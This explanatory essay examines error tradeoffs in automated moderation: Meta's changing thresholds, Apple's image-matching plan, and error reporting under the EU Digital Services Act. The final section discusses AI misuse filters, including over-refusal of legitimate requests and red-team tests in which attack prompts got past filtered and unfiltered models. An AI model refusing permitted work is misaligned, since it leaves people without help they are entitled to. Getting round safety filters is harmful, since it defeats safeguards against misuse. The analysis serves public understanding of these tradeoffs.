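Outsiders learned some of the thresholds two years later from a leak. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, which belongs to Facebook's parent company, Meta. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Meta lowered its threshold for offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%. When hateful comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%.

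If those percentages were calibrated probabilities, Meta went from treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss to treating a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful removal, or three times as bad when the content came from Palestinians. Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world. In *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, the Journal's Schechner, Horwitz and a colleague (2023) describe internal documents they had seen, including an employee's complaint that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed".

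A spokesperson explained that more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules. By the reasoning of Meta's own researchers, this does not justify a lower threshold, because if more comments from one place break the rules, more of them will score above the same threshold. A lower threshold makes sense only if missing a violation does more harm there, wrongly removing a comment does less, or the same score represents a different likelihood of a violation. The last is possible because Meta's software had trouble with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. A comment that scored 25% there might have been as likely to break the rules as one that scored 40% elsewhere. But the likelihood might also have been below 25%, in which case Meta was removing even more innocent comments than the score suggests. Meta could have found out by checking a sample of comments near the threshold.

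Meta confirmed the general policy to its Oversight Board and said the measures applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Board's December 2023 decision, *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, explains that the lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss rule-breaking content and more likely to remove acceptable content by mistake. Meta had still not restored the old thresholds by 11 December, seven weeks after the leak.

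The Board also described how Meta had made some mistakes less harmful. When its software removed copies of banned videos, Meta did not give the users "strikes", which can lead to suspension. A platform that reduces the harm of wrongful removals in this way has a better case for a low threshold, provided that it tells users.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many innocent comments it removed. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it called censorship by Meta, mostly of content supporting Palestinians, but said the cases were not necessarily representative. The leak did allow others to question the policy, and Senator Warren's office published a letter to Meta citing the Journal's report.

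### Higher thresholds in January 2025

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing content, and that for less serious violations Meta would wait for a user's report. He called this a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts, as Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes him. Few system owners have said so plainly in public which error they would rather make. But he gave no threshold or ratio, so the public could not tell how much more bad content Meta would accept.

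Meta has since published figures that bear on both errors. Prevalence is its estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules.

| Period | Share of removals that were correct | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 80–90% | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Not stated | About 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
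| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About the same | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States within a few months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. However, a company can make fewer mistakes by removing less. If it cuts removals from 1,000 posts to 250 and 15% of removals are still wrong, its mistakes fall by 75%. Meta did report taking action on less content in many areas. The share of correct removals seems to have improved only modestly, and that comparison is rough because the 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks.

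Meta still makes many enforcement mistakes. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026, but not all of that was due to the new thresholds. Meta attributed the first rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes. It attributed the next, described in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), largely to changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta attributed the fall at the end of 2025 to adjustments in automatic detection (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026) and the latest rise to real-world events (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). Outsiders can't check these explanations. Meta reported little change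 in most other categories, but bullying on Facebook rose in the first and third quarters of 2025. Adult nudity rose on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter and again on Instagram in the fourth. Meta attributed these rises largely to changes in labelling. Adult nudity then fell on Facebook in 2026.

Prevalence can also stay flat while people see more abuse, because Meta relaxed its rules when it raised its thresholds. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, points out that Meta now allows users to call LGBTQ people "mentally ill". Meta no longer counts such a post as a violation, so leaving it up can't raise the prevalence of hateful conduct.

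The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a much larger change in comments aimed at politicians. It analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased moderation. Violent threats quadrupled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), and ASIS International (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000. According to AFP's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026), Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both claims could be true, since comments about 100 politicians hardly affect an average across all of Facebook. But Meta also began showing people more political content, and a new president took office in the same month, so the new thresholds may explain only part of the rise.

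In early 2025 the same group had forecast 277 million more harmful posts a year, a figure that NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says* repeats. We can't check this forecast against Meta's reports, because they don't estimate how many rule-breaking posts the company misses. Zuckerberg promised fewer wrongful removals in exchange for more missed posts, and Meta has reported much more clearly on the wrongful removals.

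### Apple's one in a trillion

Some moderation software checks whether an image matches one in a database of known child abuse images, rather than predicting whether a post breaks a rule. It also needs a threshold, because people crop and alter pictures. Cloudflare, an internet services company that Douek praises for its candour, explained in 2019 that a strict threshold would miss abuse images and a loose one could overwhelm investigators with false reports. The company let each customer choose its own threshold.

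Apple was much more exact when it announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photos against such a database before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's staff would review an account only after about 30 matches, and Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year. To be cautious, it assumed the software might wrongly match one innocent photo in a million.

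Requiring several matches sharply reduces false positives. If each innocent photo has a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong match and the errors are independent, someone with 10,000 innocent photos has about a 1 in 100 chance of at least one wrong match, a 1 in 20,000 chance of at least two, and less than a one in a trillion chance of five or more. Apple's threshold of 30 matches left a wide margin in case the errors weren't independent, for instance because someone had taken many similar photos. It also meant that the system would not flag a person with 29 known abuse images.

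Most of the objections had little to do with this tradeoff. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan, warning that governments could force Apple to search for other material, such as political images. Apple promised to refuse such demands. A low error rate could not address this concern. Many people also objected to any scanning on their own phones.

A few critics challenged Apple's figure for the risk of false matches. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software from Apple's devices and made harmless pictures that produced false matches. Apple had calculated the risk of accidental matches, not the risk of someone deliberately sending a victim such pictures. Apple answered that a second, secret check and human reviewers would catch these false matches.

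Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. When a child safety group, the Heat Initiative, pressed it to reconsider in 2023, Apple cited the risks of surveillance and of new openings for data thieves, not false matches. Publishing the threshold had let critics examine the error calculation, but they mainly objected to the plan itself. The case is therefore weak evidence that people punish owners for stating an error rate.

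### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Apple and Meta chose which figures to publish, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to report indicators of error for their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. This breakdown could reveal a filter that works well in English and badly in Maltese, but it would not have exposed the problem with Palestinian comments in 2023, because Arabic is not an official EU language. The Act does not require platforms to publish their thresholds or cost ratios.

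A platform's error rate depends heavily on how it is defined. Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 3,000 break its rules. It removes 2,000 posts, 1,800 of them correctly, and later restores 50 after appeals. The error rate is 2.5% if it means the share of removals reversed on appeal, 10% if it means the share of removals that were wrong, and 40% if it means the share of rule-breaking posts the platform missed.

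| What the platform counts | "Error rate" |
|---|---|
| Wrongful removals, as a share of all posts | 0.02% |
| Removals reversed on appeal, as a share of removals | 2.5% |
| Wrongful removals, as a share of removals | 10% |
| Rule-breaking posts missed, as a share of rule-breaking posts | 40% |

Meta used two of these definitions in its report on the third quarter of 2025. It said that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The second figure sounds far better because it includes all the cases that nobody would have flagged, which is also why the welfare office could call its detector 95.6% accurate. Counting appeals can also make a platform look more accurate than it is, because many people don't bother to appeal, and even fewer will if the platform makes it harder.

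The European Commission prescribed templates to make the reports more alike, and platforms had to use them for data from July 2025 onwards. The first reports in this format were due in early 2026, and Meta moved its own reports to a half-yearly schedule to match. A common format makes the figures easier to find, but platforms still have different rules and users. A platform that removes only obvious spam can report a lower error rate than one that tries to remove hate speech, without being any better at moderation. To compare two platforms' detectors fairly, an auditor would have to run both on the same sample of posts, judged by the same rules.

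### Misuse filters on AI models

AI developers face a similar choice when they filter requests to their models. A filter that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon may also block a student's question about viruses. In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that such a filter would refuse an extra 0.38% of its users' requests. In January 2026, its paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a new version that refused 0.05% of requests.

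Like Meta's 0.1%, this figure is a share of all traffic, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular refusal was justified. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous and the filter caught every one, it would refuse 50 requests per 100,000, 49 of them by mistake. That may be acceptable to prevent a catastrophe, but a user whose request the filter had just refused would want to know that most refusals were mistakes.

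Developers have even less information about false negatives, since they can't count the dangerous requests their filters miss. Instead, they hire people to attack the filters or test the filters on prompts written for the purpose. In Anthropic's 2025 test, 86% of such prompts got past the unprotected model and 4.4% got past the filtered one. These figures depend on how good the attacks were, so comparing them with the refusal rate doesn't show how the developer weighs the two kinds of error. The refusals also fall mostly on people whose work resembles the misuse the filters target. A virologist deciding whether to rely on the model would learn more from the refusal rate for virology questions than from the average for all users.
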